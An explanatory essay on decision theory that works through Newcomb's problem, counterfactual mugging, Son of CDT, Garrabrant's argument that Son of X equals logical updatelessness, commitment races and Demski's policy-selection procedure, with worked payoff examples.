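# Son of X and updatelessness: which successor a decision theory would build

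## Why a decision theory might replace itself

A decision theory is a rule that uses an agent's beliefs and preferences to pick an option when the outcomes are uncertain. Philosophers mostly compare such rules by the acts they recommend. But an agent that can rewrite itself, or build another agent to act in its place, must also consider which rule this successor should use, which may not be its own. "Son of X" is a name for the successor that an agent running decision theory X would choose. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant argued in 2016 that building this successor is the same as being "updateless" (explained below) about the results of computations.

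### Newcomb's problem

The two dominant theories in the debate, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), both recommend the act with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. They differ in which probabilities they use. An EDT agent uses the probability it would give to an outcome if it learned that it had performed the act. A CDT agent uses the probability that the outcome would follow if it performed the act, holding fixed everything the act can't causally influence. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates the difference with the Kennedy assassination. Since Kennedy was certainly shot, somebody else shot him if Oswald didn't, but it doesn't follow that somebody else would have shot him if Oswald hadn't.

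The theories recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record sets two boxes before the agent. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. After the predictor has left, the agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing").

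Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. To an EDT agent, one-boxing is strong evidence that the opaque box is full. The agent therefore values one-boxing at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing at 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so it one-boxes. A CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can change the contents. If p is its probability that the opaque box is full, it values one-boxing at p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000 more, whatever p is, so it two-boxes and usually leaves with $1,000.

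Defenders of CDT accept that two-boxers end up poorer than one-boxers. Their standard answer, which Meacham sets out in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), is that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational behaviour, and such rewards don't show which act is rational. The dispute continues, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends CDT and two-boxing in the standard problem.

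Now suppose the CDT agent learns on Monday that a predictor will scan its code on Tuesday and offer it the boxes on Wednesday. On Monday the prediction has not yet been made, so the agent can still causally affect it by changing its code. If the agent leaves its code alone, it will two-box on Wednesday, the predictor will foresee this, and the agent will get $1,000. If it rewrites itself to one-box, it will get $1,000,000. By CDT's own standard, the rewriting is worth up to $999,000. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that an agent able to commit itself at this stage should do so.

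Soares and Fallenstein make the same point in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), using a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and its exact copy. Each player scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. A CDT agent that assigns probability p to its copy cooperating expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. The copy does the same, and each scores 1. But if the agent can rewrite itself before it is copied, CDT recommends becoming a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the new code and both will score 2.

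EDT agents also have reasons to want a different successor. Meacham discusses a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. An EDT agent that can see the million learns nothing more about it from its choice, so it would take both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the million out. Before looking, the agent would have much preferred a rule of taking one box whatever it saw.

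Soares and Fallenstein add a case of blackmail. An agent faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether the scandal is real, and who can predict the agent perfectly, asks it for $100 million in exactly two circumstances: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The message explains all this. An EDT agent that receives the message pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. An agent that would pay therefore expects to lose $100.2 million, nearly all of it ransom, while an agent that would refuse expects to lose only $0.6 million. If an EDT agent could choose early enough, it would choose to be an agent that refuses.

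### Counterfactual mugging and updateless decision theory

CDT and EDT agents act the same way in a problem from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), and both would want a successor that acts differently. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a version in which a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. The agent knows these rules and sees that the coin landed heads. Paying now costs $10 and gains nothing, so CDT and EDT agents both refuse.

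Before the toss, however, a plan to pay on heads has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45, while a plan to refuse is worth nothing. (Nesov's figures were $100 and $10,000, which give $4,950.) An agent that knew of the arrangement beforehand would rewrite itself to pay. It could also, as Nesov suggests, sign a contract under which refusing Omega costs it $1,000. Nesov's agent can do neither, because it learns of the arrangement only after the toss. Nesov asks whether it should still pay.

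*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) proposed a theory, later known as updateless decision theory (UDT), under which the agent should pay. A policy specifies what the agent would do after each possible set of observations, and a UDT agent follows the policy it would have chosen before observing anything. After seeing heads, it still counts the tails branch when comparing policies. By its earlier beliefs, the paying policy is worth $45 more in expectation, so it hands over the $10.

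A UDT agent can still respond to evidence, because a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations, and usually the best one does. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls, where an agent must state, before each draw, the probability that the next ball is red. The policy with the best average score is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls. An agent that revised its beliefs after every draw would give the same answer. UDT differs from ordinary learning when the agent's behaviour on one branch affects its payoff on another, as it does when Omega makes a prediction.

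An agent is reflectively stable if it would not change how it makes decisions, given the chance. Brian Skyrms's term "self-recommending" describes a closely related idea. In Meacham's version, a rule is self-recommending when the behaviour of someone who follows it is among the best available by the rule's own standard. He excuses failures that arise because an agent expects to forget things, acquire new tastes or lapse from the rule, since such an agent may want to restrict its future choices under any theory. CDT and EDT fail even without those cases. UDT seems designed to pass, since a UDT agent already does what it would have committed itself to doing, but proofs that it passes require assumptions about the fairness of its environment.

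### Son of CDT

A CDT agent that could freely modify itself would move only part of the way toward UDT.

Suppose an agent follows CDT until 7am, when it can rewrite itself. At noon it will play Newcomb's problem twice, with separate boxes and separate predictors. The early predictor scanned the agent at 6am and filled its boxes then. The late predictor will scan the code running at 8am. Let q be the agent's probability at 7am that the early predictor's opaque box is full. The agent holds q fixed when it compares successors, because nothing it does at 7am can affect what the early predictor did at 6am. The late predictor's opaque box is still empty, and its contents will depend on the code the agent installs. If the late predictor never errs, the candidate successors compare as follows.

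| What the successor does | From the early predictor | From the late predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes with both | q × $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxes with the early predictor, one-boxes with the late one | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-boxes with the early predictor, two-boxes with the late one | q × $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-boxes with both | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $1,000 |

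Whatever the value of q, a successor that one-boxes only with the late predictor has the highest expected payoff according to CDT. This successor is Son of CDT. If the early predictor foresaw the rewriting, its opaque box is empty and the successor collects $1,001,000. A successor that one-boxed with both predictors would have collected $2,000,000, because the early predictor would have foreseen that too. The CDT agent may understand this, but it still regards the early box as already full or empty, so it sees no way to fill it by giving up $1,000.

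Soares and Fallenstein state the general result that, at any time t, CDT recommends that the agent rewrite itself to choose, from then on, whichever acts come out best by a causal calculation made at t. This successor does well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins after t but still does badly in those that began before t.

Clock time stands in here for causal dependence. Suppose a predictor stored a copy of the agent's code at 6am and consults it only at 11am. The prediction comes after the rewriting, but the rewriting has no influence on it, so the successor two-boxes. Or suppose the successor plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a stranger who thinks as it does because both read the same book at 9am. The resemblance arises after the rewriting, but the stranger would have read the book and acted on it whatever the agent had done at 7am, so the successor gives the resemblance no weight.

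One objection is that a CDT agent would build something better. A CDT agent that wants as many paperclips as possible can keep control, hand over to a successor with the 7am boundary, or hand over to a successor that respects every correlation between its acts and other agents' predictions, however old. The third option should win more from predictors and so make more paperclips, and the agent chooses whatever causes the most paperclips. On this view, a CDT agent would build such a successor even though it would refuse to commit itself over old predictions.

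The reply depends on what "causes" means in CDT. The agent compares successors while holding fixed the predictions already made, and on that comparison a successor that respects every correlation gives up $1,000 with the early predictor. CDT also treats building a machine the same way as changing one's own mind. An agent that can rewrite itself at will is in effect a series of agents, each choosing the next, so if CDT favoured building the more accommodating successor, it would equally favour becoming it. The objection works only if the successor's arrival makes the predictor revise its forecast. In that case CDT does favour one-boxing, but the predictor counts as a late one because it revises its forecast after 7am.

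The same boundary appears when the other party is a copy. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that can rewrite itself at time 1, is copied at time 2, can rewrite itself again at time 3 (as can the copy), and plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy at time 4. At time 1, CDT recommends becoming a cooperator. If the agent misses that chance, CDT doesn't recommend the change at time 3, because the copy now exists and the agent's decision to rewrite itself has no causal effect on the copy's. Both then defect and score 1 each. CDT's recommendation changes, even though the agent's preferences don't, because the agent traces causes from a later time.

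The losses can be much larger than $1,000. In the "retro blackmail" problem, again from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost a wealthy AI system and the researcher $150 million each unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only when confident that the system will pay. If the researcher did not yet have the system's code, a CDT agent would rewrite itself to refuse such demands, and the researcher would not release the virus. But in retro blackmail, the researcher already has the system's original code. The system can rewrite itself before the researcher decides, and the researcher works out from the original code whether it will.

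A system that would patch itself to refuse payment is safe from the virus. A CDT system does not install the patch, because it reasons that the patch can only hurt. The researcher's decision depends on what the old code does in the researcher's analysis, which the system's present choice cannot causally affect. If the analysis shows a refusal, no virus is coming and the patch gains nothing. If it shows a payment, the virus is coming, and a patched system will lose $150 million instead of the $100 million an unpatched one would lose. The researcher follows the same reasoning, releases the virus and collects the payment.

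The system would even pay to avoid the patch. If r is the probability it assigns to the analysed version going without the patch, accepting the patch costs it r × $50 million in expectation. Soares and Fallenstein note that r can consistently be 1, in which case the system would pay $49 million to stay unpatched. No successor that CDT would choose avoids this kind of loss, and acting before the theft doesn't help, because the original code was fixed when the system was created. How much an agent loses this way depends on how many of the predictions it will face are based on that code. It would lose little if everyone it later dealt with studied its current version.

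### Whether self-replacement counts against a theory

Demski and colleagues hold that a decision theory which recommends switching to a different one is "in some sense inconsistent", as CDT does in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, likewise expect the correct theory to endorse its own use. They allow that a theory may deserve praise for revealing its own flaws, but they reserve "rational" for procedures that the best theory of choice endorses. Otherwise, they remark, people could end up worse off for being persuaded by the correct theory. They also name two causal decision theorists, Burgess and Joyce, who accept that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time.

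Many defenders of CDT see little here that they need to accept. Binding oneself on Monday and taking boxes on Wednesday are separate acts, so CDT can recommend the binding and still recommend that an agent that never bound itself take both boxes. Schwarz adds that a bound agent does not *decide* to one-box on Wednesday but carries out a plan, like an automaton, so we can learn nothing from its conduct about what a deciding agent should do. Moral philosophers similarly distinguish a standard of right action from a procedure for reaching decisions. A utilitarian can consistently think that people who constantly calculate utilities do less good than people who don't.

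The environment can also give an agent a reason to change its decision theory, whatever that theory is. If a powerful being pays a fortune to agents that choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, an agent that expects to meet this being should start choosing that way, but this doesn't make alphabetical order a sound basis for decisions. Schwarz's example, "Newcomb's Revenge", is closer to Newcomb's problem. A demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent would *two-box* in Newcomb's problem, and leaves it empty if the agent would one-box there. Everyone takes both boxes from the demon, so agents disposed to two-box in Newcomb's problem get $1,001,000 and those disposed to one-box get $1,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think the demon is less fair, or less likely to turn up, than Nozick's predictor.

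A reader of Schwarz's post objected that the two are far from equally likely. People constantly trust those they judge trustworthy, which has the structure of Newcomb's problem, and seldom punish them for being so. Schwarz replied that such cases may look common only on a crude view of what people want, since real people also care about integrity, reputation and one another. Either way, the value of a commitment depends on which agents the agent making it expects to meet. Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* considered a mirror image of Omega who rewards only agents that would have refused to pay. If the reward is $100 and the agent meets the mirror image instead of Omega with probability p, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $45 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $100. Paying is better only if p is below 9/29, about 31%.

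These examples weaken the inference from "this agent would replace its theory" to "its theory is wrong". They work less well as a defence of CDT, because CDT agents can want a different rule even when nobody is predicting them or rewarding their dispositions. Meacham takes a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan offers Eve an apple cut into infinitely many slices, each half the size of the one before. Each slice is worth its size to her, but if she takes infinitely many she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Whatever she does about the other slices, taking one more never changes whether she takes infinitely many, so as a CDT agent she takes every slice and ends at −9. A rule of stopping after a hundred slices would have left her in Eden with almost the whole apple.

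Arntzenius and his co-authors attribute Eve's bad result to her inability to bind herself, not to her decision theory. Meacham generalizes their suggestion into the principle that a bad result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He rejects the principle but works out what would follow from it. Among agents who can bind themselves, CDT and EDT both become self-recommending, and Eve stays in the garden. But a CDT agent still gets only $1,000 in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born. No act of binding then comes early enough to influence the prediction, so even an agent with every power of commitment finds no reason to change its rule.

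## Garrabrant's argument that Son of X and logical updatelessness are the same

Garrabrant's 2016 post opens with two complaints about describing an agent as the son of another. The first is that the description is opaque, because to predict Son of CDT, one must work out what a CDT agent would turn itself into and then how that less familiar agent would behave. The second is that the idea is unmotivated, because philosophers have many arguments for CDT and hardly any for the agent a CDT agent would build. Garrabrant remarks that important concepts get short names, so a person with a good reason to like Son of X would probably call it something else.

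Garrabrant argues that Son of X is a logically updateless version of X, meaning one that is updateless about the results of computations. Decision theorists already had reasons to want such an agent.

### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of π

A UDT agent has to choose its policy without using its observations. This is easy with a coin toss, since the agent doesn't know the result until it looks. It is harder with a mathematical fact such as the millionth digit of π. A designer can keep the digit out of the agent's inputs, but a powerful agent may compute it while working out the best policy. It is then unclear how the agent could choose a policy without using the digit.

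Suppose Omega replaces its coin with a distant digit of π. It asks for $10 if the digit is even, as it did for heads, and may pay $100 if the digit is odd, as it did for tails. An agent that can't yet compute the digit gives each parity a probability of one half, so it again values a policy of paying at $45 and a policy of refusing at nothing. An agent that first computes the digit and finds that it is even sees no possible world in which it collects the $100, so it refuses when Omega asks for $10.

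These two agents can be the same agent at different times. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, an earlier forum post, imagines an AI that cannot compute the digit but must write a program that can. Omega will approach the program, and the AI will receive the winnings. The AI only has to decide whether the program pays. With the payoffs above, choosing a program that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $100 if the digit is odd and loses $10 if it is even. An AI willing to bet on digits of π at all should accept. But the program will be able to compute the digit, so the request will look to it like a demand for money because 2 + 2 = 4.

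A reader of that post objected that the problem isn't well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done after verifying that the digit was even, and an agent that calculates correctly never gets that result. Omega could alter the agent's code so that the calculation comes out "even", but the agent might calculate the digit in several ways, and there is no general rule for deciding which steps to alter. Another commenter suggested comparing proofs. If "if the digit is even, the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", Omega would assume that the agent pays. This seems workable only when the digit is much harder to establish than simple facts about the agent.

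The problem can also be set up so that nobody has to imagine false mathematics. Before either Omega or the agent can compute the digit, Omega estimates the probability p that the agent will pay if the digit turns out to be even. Later, both can compute it. If the digit is even, the agent chooses whether to pay $10, and if it is odd, Omega pays the agent $100 with probability p. An agent that visibly installs a paying program at the start raises p to 1 and expects $45. If it leaves the decision to its later self, which will know the digit and refuse to pay, Omega can foresee this and set p to 0, so the agent expects nothing.

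A different objection accepts the set-up but denies that the agent should pay. When a UDT agent sees a coin land heads, it learns only which of its possible worlds it is in, so it can still value each policy across all those worlds as it did before. The result of a computation can change which worlds the agent considers possible, and therefore how it values the whole policy. One commenter concluded that such a discovery breaks UDT's assumptions and that refusing seems to be the right answer here. This is a reason to doubt that the later agent should pay, but it gives the early agent no reason to write a program that refuses.

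### Uncertainty about computations

The day before he published his argument about Son of X, Garrabrant described a failed attempt to build an agent that would be updateless about mathematics. One part of the agent proved mathematical facts, and the other chose a policy for responding to whatever the first might prove. The second part compared policies using probabilities from a "universal inductor", which is roughly a logical inductor that never sees any proofs and so is uncertain even about which axioms hold. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs.

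An agent can predict the digits of π without any axioms of arithmetic, because its inductor gives more probability to sequences with short descriptions. A short program can generate all the digits of π, while a sequence that matches π for a very long time and then departs from it needs a longer description. Once a string starts out looking like π, a powerful inductor therefore assigns accurate probabilities to its later digits, even without identifying the string as arithmetic. The policy-choosing part's probabilities already reflect the digit, so in the mugging it would behave like the agent that computed first.

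Garrabrant concluded that the attempt rested on a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. An agent can be unsure which logical theory describes its world and still predict what a given program will output. In the mugging, the agent needs to be unsure of the output. Restricting a powerful reasoner's computing power creates that uncertainty, but hiding axioms from it does not.

Others had looked for a "logical prior", starting probabilities that would treat false mathematical statements as possibly true. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* records three attempts from a September 2013 meeting of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of AI alignment. The first built up theories one axiom at a time, rejecting an axiom only if a short proof showed that it led to a contradiction. It got stuck because there can be such short proofs against both an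 axiom and its negation. The second scored theories by how close they were to being consistent, but it gave implausible answers about what would follow if a statement were true.

The attempt that the participants judged successful gave weight to theories such as ordinary arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of π is even". The agent estimated the consequences of its choices by randomly sampling valid proofs within each theory, with probabilities that depended on proof length. This approach still depends heavily on limiting the agent's reasoning, because a theory that is wrong about the digit is inconsistent and so in principle proves everything. Such a theory is useful only while the agent relies on proofs too short to expose the contradiction.

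### Choosing a program

In Garrabrant's proposal, part of the agent chooses the policy, using whatever results it can reach with a small, fixed amount of computing power. The agent will learn harder results later and can respond to them, but they don't affect the choice of policy.

Such a policy would normally be a table that assigns an act to each possible set of results from the harder computations. Garrabrant observes that a single program can replace the table, since it can run all the computations and perform the act listed for their results. Any program also yields a policy, in which the agent treats the program's output as the result it is waiting for and does whatever that output prescribes. Choosing a policy for the results of computations therefore amounts to choosing a program to run later, when more computing power is available.

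The early agent chooses a program, not just an act, and this difference matters. Suppose someone might instead offer the agent an ordinary $10 bet at even odds on whether the digit is even, and let it pick a side. An agent that had already fixed its answer by its early beliefs would have to guess. A program can compute the digit and then bet correctly, and the early agent can see that this wins $10 whether the digit is even or odd. By the early agent's beliefs, three candidate programs compare as follows.

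| Program | Value if Omega comes | Value if someone offers the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Pays Omega, guesses on the bet | $45 | $0 |
| Computes the digit, refuses Omega, bets correctly | $0 | $10 |
| Computes the digit, pays Omega, bets correctly | $45 | $10 |

The best program uses the digit for the bet but ignores it when Omega asks for money. The workshop notes credit this solution to Wei Dai's "UDT2", a version of UDT that chooses the next program to run. In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Wei Dai wrote that the proposal came from a 2011 mailing list and that it was hard to say how much computing time should go to choosing the program.

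Garrabrant then considers any agent that gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself. While it is still weak, the agent chooses the program it will run when it is stronger. The later agent follows a policy fixed before the agent had computed the hard results, so it is the logically updateless version of the early agent. It is also the early agent's "son", meaning the agent that the early agent chose to become.

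The argument does not specify how the weak agent compares programs. If the agent uses CDT, the result is both Son of CDT and logically updateless CDT, and the same holds for EDT or any other X. Garrabrant notes that standard UDT also leaves the method of comparison unspecified, and he believes people usually assume EDT.

### What the identification depends on

Garrabrant doesn't prove his claim that Son of X and logical updatelessness are the same, and neither concept had a formal definition that a proof could use. The case for equating them is that one process produces both in the situation he describes. That situation requires computing power that grows and an agent that can rewrite itself. Without growing computing power, the agent would have no harder results to be updateless about. If it couldn't rewrite itself, it would apply X again after learning the digit and refuse to pay, even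 though its earlier self would have preferred to pay.

The choice of X also affects what the successor does, because the successor inherits any flaws in X's reasoning at the time X chose it. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* supposes that Omega approaches an agent that has already become updateless, but reveals that it made its prediction before the change. Son of CDT refuses to pay, just as it two-boxes with an early predictor. Son of EDT can still pay, because becoming updateless was evidence about what Omega had predicted. Both agents are updateless in Garrabrant's sense, so knowing that an agent is updateless isn't enough to predict what it will do in a mugging.

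Garrabrant's argument is also limited by what the agent knows at the start. If Omega used the second decimal digit of π, which is 4, even a very weak agent would already know that it was even and would install a program that refuses. Son of X ignores only what the agent learns after choosing its successor. UDT as Wei Dai first described it evaluates policies from a standpoint before any observation, but an agent whose beliefs already include some results can't return to such a standpoint. Garrabrant's claim that the two are the same therefore holds only if "updateless" means updateless relative to the agent's beliefs when it chose its successor.

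### A weak agent directing a strong one

Garrabrant returned to the subject in October 2017 with *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*. "Robust delegation", which he first called "subagent alignment", is his name for the problem of how a limited agent can get a more powerful one to do its bidding. The limited agent starts in control because it designs the other, but may lose control later. In most applications, the limited agent is a human and the powerful one is an AI.

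Garrabrant argues that being updateless about the world is easier than being updateless about logic. In the usual toy models, the agent knows all of logic from the start and learns only by observing, so it never becomes more powerful. It can write out a complete policy for its later selves to follow without thinking. An agent that learns logic becomes smarter over time, and its early self is too small to hold a policy covering everything it might prove. For just 100 unfinished yes-or-no computations, a full table would need 2^100 rows, or about 10^30. The early agent has to choose a complicated program instead, which hands control to something it doesn't understand.

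Tables and programs may be interchangeable as definitions of a policy, but an agent can inspect a small table row by row. It may be unable to predict what a program will do without running it, which it doesn't yet have the computing resources to do. Garrabrant's original complaint about opacity now applies to the agent as well as the theorist studying it. Calling the successor "updateless" gives it a motivation but doesn't make it easier to predict.

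The 2017 post also connects the problem to reflective stability. Garrabrant argues that an agent's earlier and later selves will avoid conflict only if a single centre of control governs both. The centre has to be simple enough for the weak early agent to follow, and the strong later agent must still work on its behalf. (Demski and colleagues call this persistence of an agent's properties "tiling" and study the conditions for it.) One reader asked whether the early agent might at least understand the process by which its successor becomes powerful. It could then check some important facts about the process without knowing exactly what would come out. In the mugging, for example, it might be enough to prove that the program always pays Omega.

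### Trusting X to choose

One commenter on the 2016 post doubted that opacity was a reason not to build X. The commenter argued that if we trust X's decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't trust them, we are in trouble anyway. Choosing a successor is one of countless decisions X will make that we haven't analysed. The commenter accepted that reasoning about Son of X is unsatisfying, and suggested reasoning about X instead.

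This reply assumes that trust in X is all or nothing. A designer might trust a CDT agent to pursue the right goals and calculate causal effects correctly, yet still want the $1,000,000 that its successor will miss when a predictor has scanned the original code. Building that successor isn't a mistake by the agent's own standard, so more confidence in its competence wouldn't get the designer the money. The designer would have to start with a different X.

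The same commenter also made an argument about research priorities, which doesn't affect Garrabrant's claim that Son of X and logical updatelessness are the same. The commenter expected a poor decision theory to have some short-term downside, but thought other problems in AI were far more pressing, such as how to keep powerful search and learning methods aligned with what people want when data are limited. The commenter thought those problems were more likely to be fatal by default and that progress on decision theory didn't make them easier. A better understanding of AI systems built around particular tasks or acts might also make the decision theory obsolete.

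### Values that already cover counterfactuals

Another commenter thought that UDT combines two problems that need separate solutions. One is how instances of an agent in different situations can coordinate. UDT has them all follow a common policy, which the commenter compared to getting cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma by making the players identical. But the instances may not be identical, since they may have different amounts of computing power or be working on unrelated tasks. The commenter preferred to treat them as separate agents that cooperate, arguing that even unrelated agents can do this. Wei Dai replied that such cooperation might be possible, but asked how anyone knew that it was.

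The other problem is that an agent stops caring about a possibility once its observations rule it out. The commenter described this as a failure to preserve values. An agent that foresees the problem can rewrite itself so that its later self will still care, but this protects only possibilities in the future of the rewriting. It is even less clear how self-rewriting would deal with uncertainty about computations. On this view, the real task is to state values that cover counterfactual situations from the beginning. Instances of an agent would share those values but could differ in how they decide.

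This explains why Son of CDT ignores old predictions, and it would remove the need for a well-timed act of self-modification. But it requires values that make sense in worlds with different physical laws, and to agents that don't know the laws of their own world. The agent must also keep valuing every other situation while it acts in this one. The commenter thought each requirement was fairly easy to meet alone, but admitted to being "utterly confused" about meeting them together and offered no way to do it.

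*Disentangling four motivations* considers a similar idea as one of several reasons to act as UDT recommends, separate from a commitment to become Son of X. An agent may care about what happens in the world where the coin landed the other way. Unlike the commitment, this reason can apply to an agent that first hears of Omega after the toss, if the agent gives enough credence to that world. It doesn't help a standard CDT agent, whose acts have no effects there. It also seems to fail when a digit of π replaces the coin. Once the agent knows the digit is even, caring about the odd case means caring about an impossible world, which the post calls "nonsensical".

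The agent might instead suspect that it is in a simulation Omega is running to make its prediction. Paying could then cause the real agent to receive the money, so even a CDT agent that never had a chance to commit itself would have a reason to pay. But Omega might simulate an agent with different goals, which would not want to enrich the real one. It is also doubtful that anyone could simulate a world in which an even digit is odd, though a simulator might deceive the agent about its calculation.

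Another option is to reject theories that revise their beliefs before choosing, and adopt UDT outright. According to the post, the best reason to do so is that such theories have trouble with evidence about one's own existence and location, but there is still no compelling reason to ignore mathematical facts that one knew from the start. Of the four motivations, the post describes the commitment to become Son of X as relatively unproblematic, as long as nobody expects it to cover those facts.

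A commenter on that post suggested why an agent might care about the impossible case. An agent that knows a digit is odd has no direct reason to bargain with a counterpart that found it even, since no such counterpart could exist. But it may have reason to bargain with an agent that doesn't know the digit, and that agent has to take both of the others seriously. The ignorant agent has the same role as the weak early agent in Garrabrant's argument, except that it need not be an earlier stage of the agent that knows.

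## How much to work out before choosing a successor

Garrabrant's proposal doesn't specify how much computing the weak early agent should do before it chooses the program it will run later. In a comment on the 2016 post, Wei Dai described the risks of doing too little and too much. If the agent stops too early, its probabilities for mathematical statements are so noisy that it may choose a terrible program. If it continues for too long, it learns facts, such as the digit in the π mugging, that it would have done better not to know when it made its commitments.

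### The race to commit

The trade-off gets worse when several groups build AI systems that will bargain with one another. A system that fixes its program early can commit to a hard line, and a rival that is still thinking may work out the commitment and give way. Each builder therefore has a reason to give its system less time to think than would otherwise be best, so that it commits first and doesn't learn what the others have committed to. Wei Dai wanted to avoid this race but didn't know how.

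*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the general form of the race using the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed toward each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but the worst outcome for both is that neither does. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because an opponent who cares only about consequences will now swerve. If both throw out their wheels, they crash. In the general race, committing early means committing before learning much about the other agent, rather than early in clock time. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have an incentive to do it early.

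Kokotajlo argues that intelligence may not prevent the crash, because the pressure to go first makes agents commit before they have thought enough to know which commitments are better. For example, two AI systems might each resolve early to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for dividing the gains from a deal. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into a war that neither wanted.

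Someone replying to Wei Dai suggested treating the computing time as a parameter, namely the stage of a logical inductor at which the agent chooses its program. One could then try to prove that the agent does well on sufficiently distant problems if the parameter is large enough. The respondent conceded that this wouldn't solve the problem, but said it might show what a solution would achieve. Such a proof would not establish how long an agent should think when a rival may commit first.

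Another commenter feared that agents free to choose any successor could get stuck in blackmail that harms both sides. The commenter proposed allowing only a weak successor that could consult an oracle about each possible policy. But as a reader pointed out, this restriction seems to achieve little if the successor can still build further agents and give them its resources.

### Policy selection

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Abram Demski turned the idea of a computing-time parameter into a definite procedure. The procedure relies on a logical inductor, whose probabilities are prices in a market where simple programs, called traders, bet on mathematical statements. Traders that bet well gain influence.

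Suppose the agent has to act using the inductor's beliefs at stage n. It first runs the inductor to a much earlier stage f(n), such as the logarithm of n. (With logarithms to base 2, if n is a million, f(n) is about 20.) It uses these early beliefs to choose a program. It then runs the inductor on to stage n and gives the later beliefs to the program, which outputs an act. Writing m for f(n), the agent chooses

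best(n) = argmax over programs p of E_m[ U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p ].

E_m is the expected value according to the beliefs at stage m, and U(x) is the agent's utility in problem x. The formula refers to an unspecified x because n may be too large a number for the agent to have good beliefs about at the early stage. At that stage, the agent estimates how well each program would do on whatever problem it is choosing for, and the program can look at the details later.

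Now and then the agent runs a random program instead, at moments that the early stage can't predict. This exploration corrects false beliefs that would otherwise persist. For example, an agent offered a choice between $5 and $10 might believe that taking the $10 would cost it money. If it never explored, it would never take the $10, so it wouldn't learn that the belief was false.

Demski calls the procedure "not quite just a reformulation of son-of-X". If the early stage can choose any program, it could choose one that ignores the later beliefs and forms its own, so the difference from Son of X would be slight. But most of the programs that do well in familiar problems are quick calculations that rely on the inductor for the difficult reasoning. A program that picks the act with the highest expected value only has to compare a few numbers. One that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma might mainly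 look up the probability that the other player will cooperate. An agent limited to such programs would decide how to use its later beliefs without designing a new way of forming them. That would ease Garrabrant's worry about a weak agent handing control to something it doesn't understand, though the procedure doesn't impose that limit.

Paul Christiano asked which problems policy selection got right that Wei Dai's UDT2 got wrong. Demski didn't expect there to be any, but thought policy selection had the advantages of being precisely defined and of using f to control how updateless the agent was.

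In the π mugging, the agent learns to pay if the digit is too hard for the inductor to work out by stage f(n). A slower-growing f extends this to easier digits, but the agent then takes longer to reach reasonable policies. Demski considers this a real trade-off, because an agent that is updateless about easier mathematics has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

Policy selection also handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is weaker than the agent. Suppose the predictor can run the inductor only to stage g(n), before n. By stage n, the agent can work out what the predictor did. An agent that chose its act at that point would treat the contents of the opaque box as settled and take both boxes, and even a weak predictor could learn to expect this. With policy selection, the agent chooses its program at stage f(n). If f(n) is early enough compared with g(n), the predictor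 can reproduce the choice and respond to it. At stage f(n), the agent doesn't know what the predictor will do, but it expects the opaque box to be full if it chooses a one-boxing program, so it chooses such a program.

The best program depends on the predictor's rule for filling the box. If the predictor fills it whenever it predicts at least a 95% chance that the agent will one-box, the agent does best to one-box slightly more than 95% of the time. With the usual prizes, two-boxing the rest of the time earns an extra $1,000 on those occasions, which adds almost $50 on average. If the amount in the box is proportional to the predicted probability of one-boxing, the agent does best to one-box every time.

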